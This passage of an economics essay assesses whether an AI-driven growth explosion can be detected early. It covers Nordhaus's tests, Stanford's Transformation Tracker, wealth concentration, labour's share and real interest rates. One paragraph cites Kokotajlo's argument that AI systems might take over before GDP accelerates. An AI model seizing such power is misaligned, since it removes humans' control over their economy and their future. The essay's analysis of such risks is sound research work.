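| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Published estimates from about 0.7 to 1.25 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth | Rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | – |
| Capital share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
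| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Down by 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative | – |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Intellectual property: 2.8% in 1960, 6.4% in 2012. Information-processing equipment: 1.8%, then 3.7% | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains | TFP accelerates in industries that use computers | No general acceleration between 1987–2000 and 2000–14 | Negative | – |

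The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure. For 1965 to 2014, Nordhaus estimates it at 1.19 if he assumes that technology favours neither capital nor labour, and at 0.83 if he allows technology to steadily favour one of them. In the model, the higher value leads to explosive growth and the lower one to stagnation. The data don't show which estimate is right, because a rising capital share could mean either that machines easily replace workers or that technology has increasingly favoured machines.

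A single elasticity also combines very different kinds of capital. A paper on 16 advanced countries over two centuries, summarised by Marginal Revolution (2025), found that machinery replaces labour, whereas buildings make labour more useful. Nordhaus estimates an elasticity for information-processing equipment alone of 1.57 over 1929–2015, but only 0.71 since 2000.

The test of capital relative to output requires more than the model implies. Nordhaus expects the ratio, with capital corrected for quality, to rise ever faster. In the example above, the ratio rises, but its growth slows from 10 per cent a year at first to about 5 per cent in year 90. If capital is valued at its production cost, the ratio falls.

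The test for hidden gains uses industries that buy computers and have easily measured output. If statisticians underestimate how fast an airline's computers are improving, they will record more flights from apparently unchanged equipment and count the extra flights as TFP growth. TFP growth rose from 2.1 to 3.2 per cent a year in air transport but fell in rail, trucking and farming.

This test misses gains in the technology that consumers buy. Nordhaus puts spending on it at about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Understating its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would therefore lower measured national productivity growth by 0.25 points, not the 0.025 points he calculates. That is still well below the slowdown of about 1.3 points after 2005, but it isn't negligible.

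The implied dates are the weakest part of the exercise. Nordhaus extended the capital share in a straight line to 80 per cent, although the share doesn't follow a straight line in his own model. An observer using this method in year 20 of the example above would expect the share to reach 80 per cent in another 110 years, but it would take 69. For information capital, the date depends on how its share is assumed to grow. Intellectual property and information-processing equipment together rose from 4.6 to 10.1 per cent of capital between 1960 and 2012. If that share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 80 per cent around 2150, but at the same number of percentage points each year it will take more than six centuries.

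The 2021 paper used little newer data on capital. In Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the productivity file dates from 2019, but the capital stock file dates from June 2014. Nordhaus still called his conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative". He added that the tests could give early warning, in the introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces.

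### Objections to the tests

Robin Hanson argued in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data count against the model itself. Four of its six predictions had the wrong sign in the 2015 version, and he thought the best estimates of the elasticity were below one. He asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted better. Evidence against this model doesn't show that every kind of singularity is far away, since other models are possible. Hanson overstates how settled the elasticity is, as Nordhaus cites respectable estimates above and below one, but his main point is sound.

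Past data may also reveal little about a technology that can replace workers entirely. Nordhaus himself gives the example of aircraft pilots. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but it has no limit when the aircraft needs none. Machines and workers may look like poor substitutes as long as each process needs at least one person. Once no one is needed, the elasticity of substitution could rise sharply above estimates from earlier decades.

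Nordhaus expects plenty of warning before labour's share of income disappears. In the table's example, growth is between 5 and 15 per cent a year for about forty years. That length of warning depends on a constant elasticity and a smooth path, and a sudden change in what machines can do would shorten it.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI Economic Indicators on 10 June 2026. One part, first called the Takeoff Tracker and now the Transformation Tracker, updates Nordhaus's exercise every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines the event the researchers are looking for as an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster.

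The lab kept Nordhaus's tests for productivity growth, the capital share and information capital, and dropped the other three. It left out the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It left out hidden productivity gains because there is no regular source of data, but it plans to add them using GDP-B, the measure that includes free goods. It left out the ratio of capital to output because the ratio might rise at first, as firms accumulate equipment, but should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more and more output.

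The researchers added output growth, real interest rates and two measures of energy use. They also added two "network-adjusted" capital shares, which measure how much of the money spent on a product ends up with owners of capital along the whole supply chain:

network-adjusted share = the producer's own payments to capital + Σ (spending on each input × that input's network-adjusted share)

Suppose a server sells for $1,000. The manufacturer pays $200 in wages, keeps $300 for its owners and spends $500 on parts. If 60 per cent of the spending on parts ultimately goes to capital, the network-adjusted share is 30 + (0.5 × 60), or 60 per cent of the server's price. Replacing all of the manufacturer's own workers with machines that cost the same would raise the share only to 80 per cent, because people still help to make the parts. At 100 per cent, machines would make more machines without any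 paid human work in the supply chain. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever sector has the highest figure.

To classify an indicator, the researchers compare it with simulated histories:

1. They fit a straight trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, and measure how far the indicator tends to stray from the trend and how long it takes to return. They first convert shares to logarithms of odds, so that the simulations can't exceed 100 per cent.
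2. They generate many artificial histories with the same behaviour and refit the trend to each one, which allows for uncertainty about the trend.
3. They continue each history after 2019 around the level that the trend had reached in 2010.
4. They compare the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated averages.

A result at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as "mild" evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th as "strong". A result at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory", and anything else is "neutral".

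In the 1 July 2026 version of *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two indicators strong, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". An earlier version had three mild and seven neutral ratings. The only change was that real interest rates moved from neutral to mild, although the lab's description of them stayed the same.

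The tracker rated labour productivity growth neutral, with "no break from recent levels". Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, had argued in February that AI's productivity take-off was visible. The two statements are compatible because the tracker is designed to detect much larger changes. It would rate growth of 20 per cent strong immediately. But if annual noise is 1.5 percentage points, as assumed earlier, and the 2010 level is the old average, it would give a return to the faster growth of the late 1990s at least a mild rating in only about 56 per cent of years, and a strong one in about 26 per cent.

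### How much do the positive ratings mean?

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching the 80th percentile and being rated positive, so on average 2.4 would do so by chance. Six did in July. If the indicators were independent, the probability of six or more doing so by chance would be about 2 per cent.

But the indicators are not independent. Labour productivity depends on output, electricity accounts for much of primary energy, and two indicators include software in the capital stock. If the twelve indicators formed four independent groups of three, and all three in a group always got the same rating, the probability of six or more positive ratings would be 18 per cent. The true probability depends on correlations that the lab does not report, but a joint simulation of all twelve series would provide it.

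The 2010 baseline is a larger problem, because an indicator can get a strong rating even if its trend has not changed. If a series rises each year by a tenth of its usual deviation from the trend, by 2026 it will be 1.6 of those deviations above its 2010 level, which is about the 95th percentile.

Both strong ratings in July, for the capital share of income and for software and research and development (R&D) as a share of business assets, have this weakness. In each case the lab says the indicator "continues its historical upward trend". Nordhaus's two positive tests, a decade earlier, were for almost the same quantities, and he concluded from them that the singularity was about a century away. Without the two strongly rated indicators, four of the remaining ten are positive. The probability of at least four positives is 12 per cent even if all ten are independent.

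The researchers deliberately chose a baseline under which an indicator that was falling before 2019 counts as evidence only if it returns to its earlier level, not if it merely falls more slowly. They also want a continuing upward trend to count. This is reasonable if Nordhaus's model is right, because in the model the capital share rises steadily for decades before growth looks unusual. But readers can't tell from such a rating whether they are seeing the early stage of a transformation or an old trend with another cause. The lab could separate the two by also publishing ratings against a baseline that extends each old trend to the present.

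### Which indicators should move first?

The next table orders the twelve indicators by when each should respond to an AI-driven transformation. No economy has yet gone through such a change, so the order is based on how each indicator works. The order is only approximate within the group that should respond during the build-up.

| Indicator | When it should move | How easily something else could move it | July 2026 |
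|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate, ten years | Before the change, if investors expect it | Very easily: central-bank policy, government borrowing | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | While firms build capacity | Easily: an investment bubble, dearer chips | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | While firms build capacity | Easily: weather, electric cars, new factories | Mild |
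| Software as a share of software and R&D | As firms adopt AI | Easily: weak research spending | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | As firms adopt AI | Easily: an old trend, cheaper buildings | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | As the making of computers becomes automatic | Less easily: high profits when chips are scarce | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | When one supply chain needs little labour | Less easily: high profits in one sector | Neutral |
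| Capital share of income | As machines replace workers in many industries | Easily: market power, housing, the business cycle | Strong |
| Labour productivity growth | After firms have reorganised | Easily: the business cycle, an investment boom | Neutral |
| TFP growth | After firms have reorganised | Less easily: unusually intensive use of workers and machines | Neutral |
| Growth in primary energy use | Late | Easily: weather, recessions, efficiency | Neutral |
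| Output growth | Last | Easily for small changes, hardly at all above 10 per cent a year | Neutral |

The indicators that should respond first to an acceleration are generally also the easiest for other causes to move. In July, all four of these were rated mild, and the three for output and productivity were rated neutral. The start of a transformation might produce this pattern, but so would an investment boom that never pays off.

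Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but the Stanford researchers expect them to rise. Their view fits his model better, because in his equations each dollar of capital produces more and more output.

Investment may be the earliest evidence of what firms expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms made capital investments of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In the researchers' model, a productivity boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending. This estimates what the firms must believe if they are investing sensibly, and they could be wrong.

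Information capital is an ambiguous indicator because its recorded value depends on prices as well as quantities. Between 1990 and 2012, information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 to 3.7 per cent of private capital because it became cheaper, even though its quantity grew faster than output. A chip shortage can raise the share without adding any computing power. The lab reports that this equipment's share of all business equipment has returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s. That earlier peak accompanied a real but temporary productivity boom.

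Engineers measure electricity directly, so statisticians need no price index to interpret the figures. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.2 per cent of American generation. Adding five such centres a year would raise growth in generation by about one percentage point. That would be noticeable, because American generation hardly grew between the mid-2000s and 2019. The same centres would add no more than about 0.4 points to growth in primary energy use, which also includes fuel for cars, heating and industry.

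Flat energy use would be weak evidence against a transformation. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. The Stanford researchers still expect rapid growth to need much more energy, because the economy would build and run far more machines. Rising electricity use shows only that firms are running more equipment, not that the equipment is producing anything valuable.

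Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (July 2026) called a fall in labour's share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. This follows if agents replace workers easily, but the share also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, and in the United States it was already falling before such agents existed. A rise in the network-adjusted capital share for electronics would be harder to attribute to other causes, because that share should rise if machines are taking over the production of computers. The lab found it flat or slightly lower, so the rise in the capital share across the whole economy has not come from a computer industry that needs less and less labour.

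A new technology affects output and productivity late because it must first spread. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, workers used generative AI in 4.1 per cent of all working hours in late 2024 and 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. Even if it made those hours 30 per cent more productive, the rise in use would have added about 0.5 per cent to the level of output, which is too little to stand out in the national figures.

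## Would a sudden concentration of wealth be a sign?

The owners of an important new technology may grow rich before it visibly affects national output, so a sudden concentration of wealth might be an early sign of faster growth. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI systems might even take over before GDP accelerates. The historical evidence for wealth as a sign is mixed. Fortunes grew as British industry sped up, and in America they grew decades before productivity sped up, but they also grew while productivity growth was slow.

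### The argument and an example

The argument has four premises:

1. A new mode of production starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest.
2. Its first owners earn exceptional returns, because few others can yet supply what they sell.
3. These owners are few, and they keep most of their stake as it grows.
4. Somebody measures their wealth before the new sector is large enough to move national totals.

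Hanson (1998) argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that a new technology could switch the world economy to much faster growth only if it greatly raised the return on investment. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the historical example of early industrialists, who started with far less capital than landowners but quickly overtook them because industry earned higher returns than land and could expand more easily.

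The example is again a sector that starts at 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. After five years the sector is 32 times larger, but total growth has only reached about 5.6 per cent. The last column of the table shows the value of the sector's firms, assuming that half of the sector's output is profit, investors pay 20 times annual profits for them, and national wealth is always five times output.

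| Years elapsed | Sector's share of output | Total growth over the next year | Sector's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 12.2% | 19% |
| 9 | 28% | 30% | 56% |

If random variation in annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, growth of 5.6 per cent is less than two standard deviations above normal and could be mistaken for an ordinary boom. By then the sector's owners hold more than a twentieth of national wealth. If they are a few hundred people, anyone who follows lists of the rich will have noticed them, but if they are pension funds with millions of members, wealth will have grown without becoming much more concentrated.

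Investors who foresee the sector's growth will pay more than 20 times profits. If they pay 100 times profits, the sector would make up 7.3 per cent of wealth after three years, when total growth is only 3.7 per cent. Much of the early warning therefore comes from investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

### Who has proposed it

The economist Jeremy Greenwood came close to proposing this sign in *The Third Industrial Revolution* (1997), although he looked at wages rather than wealth. He observed that the price of new technology was falling fast, wage inequality was rising sharply and productivity growth had slowed, and asked, "could these herald the dawn of another industrial revolution?"

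Greenwood argues that firms need skilled workers to learn how to use new machines. Demand for these workers raises their pay, while the time spent on learning holds back measured productivity. Wealthy people also do well at first because they can invest in the new opportunities, but their profits shrink as the best ideas run out. In the United States, the best-paid quarter of workers earned 53 per cent more than the worst-paid quarter in 1970 and 75 per cent more in 1988.

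Greenwood dated the possible revolution to 1974. In the model he describes, productivity growth takes about 20 years to exceed its old rate, and the level of productivity takes about 40 years to return to its old path. American productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, but only for about ten years, and output per hour never returned to its pre-1973 path. The inequality he saw as an early sign therefore preceded only a temporary boom.

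Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* reports a similar prediction about AI from the blog No Set Gauge. Inequality may grow sharply just before a singularity, as some people handle the transition better than others. It would then stop changing, because AI would do all the work and everyone's capital would earn about the same return. The prediction rests on reasoning about an unprecedented event, so past data can test only its first part.

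### Profits and wages in early industrial Britain

The best historical case for the marker is economic historian Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Allen named this lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Profits grew from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

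In Allen's model, new technology increased the demand for capital. Savings came from people who owned property, so capital was scarce at first and its owners earned high returns while wages stagnated. They invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital to make full use of the technology. Wages then began to rise with productivity. His figures, in per cent a year, show the sequence:

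| Period | Output per worker | TFP | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 1.61 |

Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker rose by about 21 per cent while wages did not rise, which is enough to lower labour's share of income from 60 to 50 per cent. This fall is easier to detect than the faster growth behind it, because the gap between output and wages accumulates. If labour's share typically deviated from its trend by 1.5 points a year, independently of other years, about ten years of data would have shown a significant decline. With annual noise of the same size, the 0.37-point rise in the growth rate of output per worker would have taken about 65 years to detect.

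Nobody had such data, and Engels published his account just as the pause was ending. The profit share also rose while growth was accelerating, not before, so better statistics might have helped people detect the change sooner but would not have helped them predict it.

Gregory Clark disputes that the pause happened. He thinks that wages rose faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, which would mean that workers gained the most. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. But Allen calculates profits by subtracting wages and land rents from national output, so an error in any of those three estimates also distorts the profit share.

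Lists of the rich would have been less informative than profits. Richard Arkwright, who began as a barber, made an enormous fortune from cotton spinning and left about £500,000 when he died in 1792. But the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of the richest people in Britain were still landowners until about 1880. If he is right, industrialists took a century to displace the landowners, much longer than *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggests.

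### American fortunes

The United States provides several more cases, although no single measure of wealth covers them all. The economist Thomas Piketty gives rough estimates of the wealth of the richest 1 per cent during the Gilded Age, the decades after the Civil War when fortunes were made in railways, oil and steel. For the 1920s and the dot-com boom, Piketty and Emmanuel Saez used tax records to estimate the top 1 per cent's share of income, including capital gains.

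| Episode | Concentration | Growth | Value as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1770–1850 | Profits rose from 20% to over 40% of income | Output per worker sped up from 0.26% to 1.12% a year | Correct, but not early |
| Gilded Age | Top 1% held about 32% of wealth in 1870 and 45% in 1910 | Output per hour grew by 1.8% a year in 1870–1920 and 2.8% in 1920–70 | Correct, but decades early |
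| 1920s | Top 1% received about 15% of income in 1920 and 24% in 1928 | Output fell by about a quarter in 1929–33, but productivity kept improving | False alarm for output |
| Dot-com boom | Top 1% received about 15% of income in 1995 and 22% in 2000 | Productivity growth was high until 2004, then low | Correct for a temporary rise, but not early |
| Since 2000 | Labour's share of output fell from 63.9% to 53.0% | Productivity growth was low from 2005 to 2019 | False alarm for at least 15 years |

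The Gilded Age row uses Robert Gordon's figures for output per hour. They show growth accelerating so long after the first great fortunes that the two may have little to do with each other. An observer in 1880 who expected faster growth within ten years would have been wrong, and could not have known that it would come later.

The great fortunes of the 1920s reflected both real progress and a bubble. Factories were finally gaining from electric motors, but share prices rose far more than those gains justified, then fell by almost 90 per cent between 1929 and 1932. The economic historian Alexander Field found that American technology advanced quickly in the 1930s, even as the great fortunes were shrinking. Similarly, after the dot-com boom, the top 1 per cent's share of income had fallen back to about 17 per cent by 2002, while productivity growth remained high for another two years.

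Growth can also be fast without wealth becoming concentrated. In a later paper, Allen divides the last four centuries into phases and finds that wages rose and became more equal in the leading economy between 1867 and 1973. That phase includes the fastest productivity growth in American history, which an observer who relied on concentrated wealth as a sign would have missed.

### What else can concentrate wealth?

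Fortunes can grow for reasons that have nothing to do with new production. The table lists an observation that helps to identify each cause.

| Cause | What an observer should see |
|---|---|
| New production | Revenue and quantities rise together while the price of each unit falls |
| Monopoly | Prices stay high or rise although costs fall, and rivals cannot enter |
| Resource rents | Profits follow the price of oil, land or another scarce input, while quantities hardly change |
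| Lower interest rates | Houses, bonds and old companies all gain value, without higher earnings |
| Speculation | Valuations rise much faster than revenue or realistic forecasts of it |

A fall in interest rates can greatly increase the concentration of wealth. An asset whose income grows at a rate g is worth next year's income divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require. If next year's income is $3, r is 5 per cent and g is 2 per cent, the asset is worth $100. If r falls to 4 per cent, it is worth $150, although it produces no more than before. People who own many assets then become much richer relative to people who live on wages.

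Falling prices do not rule out monopoly. Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by around 1880, while the price of kerosene kept falling. Comparing prices with production costs is more useful. If costs fall much faster than prices and no rival can undercut the leading firm, its profits partly reflect market power.

Monopoly could also concentrate wealth without speeding up growth. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho warns that without competition policy and other reforms, AI might cause the greatest inequality in history but no take-off in growth. In that case, even a record concentration of wealth would be a false sign of acceleration.

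A sudden concentration of wealth often has several causes at once. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that the AI boom is not a pure bubble, because core firms have real revenue and equipment is genuinely scarce. But it also warns that private valuations are opaque, that a few firms receive much of the funding, and that chip sales may reflect temporary scarcity or duplicate orders.

### Why is labour's share falling?

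In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming. The Tribune reports that this was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Small differences between recent quarters mean little, because statisticians keep revising the figures. GDN Online reported a first estimate of 52.9 per cent for the second quarter, and Fortune (2026) later gave 52.8. That estimate must since have been raised to at least 53.0, or the third-quarter share would not have been the lowest on record.

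A broader measure, the share of all domestic income that goes to pay and benefits, also set a record. It fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. The full year was likely to be the first since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Company profits reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic.

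Labour's share equals real hourly pay divided by output per hour, if statisticians adjust both for inflation with the same price index. If pay kept growing at its latest annual rate of 1.0 per cent and output per hour at 2.1 per cent, labour's share would fall by about 0.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, a fall as large as Britain's during Engels' pause would take about 17 years.

The same calculation over a longer period shows why pay and productivity figures need to be compared carefully. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, productivity has risen by 66 per cent since the end of 2000 and real hourly pay by 25 per cent. If both figures were adjusted with the same price index, they would imply that labour's share fell from 63.9 per cent to about 48 per cent. It actually fell to 53.0 per cent, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap between productivity and pay growth. Most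 of the rest comes from adjusting pay and output with different price indices.

Much of the decline in labour's share of output happened too early for AI to have caused it. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. Haver Analytics, which defines output differently, finds that most of the decline came between 2000 and 2022, when the share fell from 69 to 61 per cent. Using data to early 2026, it found that the further fall many people expect from AI had not yet happened. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) compared the United States with early industrial Britain three years before ChatGPT was released.

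Economists have proposed several causes, which may all have contributed:

- Bargaining power: Unions have lost members, and the Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, sees little sign of a recovery. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute considers workers' lack of leverage the main cause.
- Globalisation: Firms replaced domestic production with cheaper imports. McGeever notes that this force is weakening, so it explains the 2000s better than the last few years.
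- Dominant firms: Very productive companies that employ few people have gained a larger share of the market.
- Taxes: Lower taxes on profits make machines cheaper relative to workers.
- Measurement: Many partners in investment and professional firms now receive their pay as business profits, so some of the decline is only a change of label.

The technology boom also helps explain the pace of the recent decline. Information-technology companies earned about 30 per cent of the profits of the large firms in the S&P 500 over the past year, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about six times as much as the retailer Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

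As such firms grow, labour's share of total income falls even if no firm replaces any workers. If labour receives 30 per cent of output in one sector and 58 per cent elsewhere, its total share falls by 1.4 points when the first sector grows from 10 to 15 per cent of the economy. In this case, spending on chips and data centres lowers labour's share long before AI does much of people's work.

Gregory Daco, chief economist of EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the split between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. Loukas Karabarbounis of the University of Minnesota thinks AI could already be contributing to the split. If it performs some tasks of highly paid workers, they may stay employed but earn less, and labour's share would fall without a rise in unemployment. Economists could test this by checking whether pay has fallen more in occupations that use AI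 heavily than in similar occupations that do not.

### The revenues and valuations of AI firms

If AI is the small sector in the example, its firms' revenue should keep growing very quickly. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, although a report less than two months earlier had put it at just over $40 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

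None of these figures is audited. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so it can be far above what they earned over the past year. A private valuation is also less reliable than a market price, because a price negotiated for a small part of the company is applied to every share.

If both revenue figures are right, the two firms' sales equal about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Their share of output is lower, because they buy much of their computing power from other firms and sell abroad. A sector that produced 0.4 per cent of GDP and doubled every year would raise total growth from 3 to nearly 6 per cent within about three years. Most fast-growing companies slow down well before their revenue reaches $100 billion, so continued annual doubling above that level would be stronger evidence of acceleration than any valuation.

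Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is a listed company with audited annual accounts. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The revenue is real, but it comes largely from other technology firms that are still waiting for their own investments to pay off. Jason Draho of UBS says Nvidia could face competition in the coming years, which could make such large profits harder to earn. If chip prices fall while sales keep growing, Nvidia's gains came mainly from new production. If sales fall too, temporary scarcity or overinvestment is the likelier explanation.

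### Wealth statistics arrive late

The main American survey of household wealth, the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, takes place every three years, and the 2022 results came out in October 2023. The survey deliberately leaves out people on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. Researchers who estimate wealth from tax records also have to wait for their data, often for about two years.

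The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly estimates of how household wealth is distributed within about three months of each quarter's end. They show that the top 1 per cent of households held about 23 per cent of wealth in 1989 and nearly 32 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The rise is large but not sudden, and most of it came before 2020. Between surveys, these estimates depend heavily on the current prices of shares and houses. Daily rankings of billionaires depend even more on share prices, and also on the latest funding rounds of private companies.

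Timely wealth figures therefore add little to what share prices already show, while figures based on surveys or tax returns may arrive years later. In the worked example, total growth rises from 3.7 to 12.2 per cent between the third and seventh years. A survey taken in the third year and published in the fourth would still give useful warning. If the timing were unlucky, the next survey would not appear until growth was already obviously abnormal.

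### Could growth accelerate without concentration?

Competition can pass the gains from a new technology to customers before its owners become very rich. In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations since 1948. Even that share can create a fortune. If an innovation is worth 10 per cent of output each year, innovators who keep 2.2 per cent of its value earn profits of 0.22 per cent of output a year. If their firms are valued at 20 times annual profits and national wealth is five times output, the firms are worth almost 1 per cent of national wealth.

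In *History of Transition Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that first movers have gained less from each successive transition. He measures their gains mainly by the share of later people descended from them. A single lineage of early humans displaced almost all others, but when farming spread through Europe, only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population came from the invading farmers, and the rest came from locals who had learned to farm. Western Europeans made up about 18 per cent of the world's population in 1500, and Hanson doubts that more than half of the people alive today descend from them.

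Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity* explains this trend by the spread of information and the growing interdependence of economies. Inventors no longer have to displace people who can copy their inventions. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expects only moderate inequality in the next transition.

But descendants are a poor measure of wealth, and Hanson acknowledges that Western Europe gained more in output than in population. His comparison of whole peoples also doesn't measure inequality within a country, and Engels' pause took place within Britain, the first country to industrialize. A reader objected that AI may be harder to copy than earlier inventions, because a firm can keep the program on its own computers and sell only its services. The owners' share of the gains would then depend on whether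 rivals can build something as good.

If they can, prices will fall and profits will stay ordinary. McGeever cites Tiffany Wilding of the investment firm PIMCO, who thinks AI could make health care and business services cheaper, which would raise real incomes even without large pay rises. Such an acceleration would appear in prices and in the quantities people buy, but might hardly change the distribution of wealth.

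## Would financial markets show it first?

Financial markets could show an acceleration before economic statistics do, because prices reflect what investors expect, change daily and are not revised later. The most widely discussed market indicator is the real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation. In standard theory, it rises sharply once investors expect much faster growth. Yet American bond yields have tended to fall around releases of new AI models, and economists disagree about why.

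### Why expected growth should raise real rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates must rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Faster technological progress also raises what firms can earn on new equipment, which makes them compete harder for funds. The Ramsey formula, named after the British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, describes the effect on saving:

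real rate = ρ + θ × g

ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. If θ is 1, people whose consumption doubles value an extra dollar half as much. Economists usually assume a θ between 0.5 and 5. The table sets ρ at 1 per cent.

| Expected growth | Real rate, θ = 0.5 | Real rate, θ = 1 | Real rate, θ = 2 |
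|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They point out that fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. A very high real rate could therefore mean that investors expect either explosive growth or disaster.

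The yield on a long-term bond is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over its life. Suppose θ is 1 and everyone knows that growth will jump from 2 to 30 per cent in twenty years. The 20-year rate would stay at 3 per cent, but the 30-year rate would be about 12 per cent, so comparing the two would show roughly when investors expected the change.

This signal is much weaker if investors are unsure whether growth will jump. In the same example, a bond that pays $1 in thirty years is worth 41 cents if growth stays normal and 2 cents if it jumps. If investors give the jump a 10 per cent chance, the bond is worth about 37 cents, and its yield is 3.3 per cent instead of 3. Even a 50 per cent chance raises the yield only to 5.1 per cent. Ordinary interest rates therefore suggest that confidence in explosive growth isn't widespread, but investors could still think it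 has a modest chance of happening.

### Do real rates follow growth in practice?

Several earlier studies found only a weak relationship between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues think this is partly because the studies estimated expected inflation poorly. Researchers usually inferred it from past inflation, but the two can differ. In September 2023, for example, American inflation over the previous year was 3.7 per cent, while forecasters expected 2.7 per cent. An estimate based on past inflation would have made the real rate look one percentage point too low.

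Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, and they subtract an allowance for the risk that a government will default. They find that long-term real rates are higher when forecasters expect faster growth, and that the two rise and fall together. High ten-year rates have also tended to precede fast growth over the following ten years. To test whether growth expectations cause the change in rates, they look at bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates, and find that rates rose in these cases too.

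This evidence covers only ordinary growth rates, so applying it to growth of 30 per cent relies on the theory. The comparison with later growth also rests on few independent observations, because the American bond data start in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, which is only enough time for two separate ten-year periods.

In the January 2023 blog post that later became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong, and thought it reasonable to start by trusting the markets.

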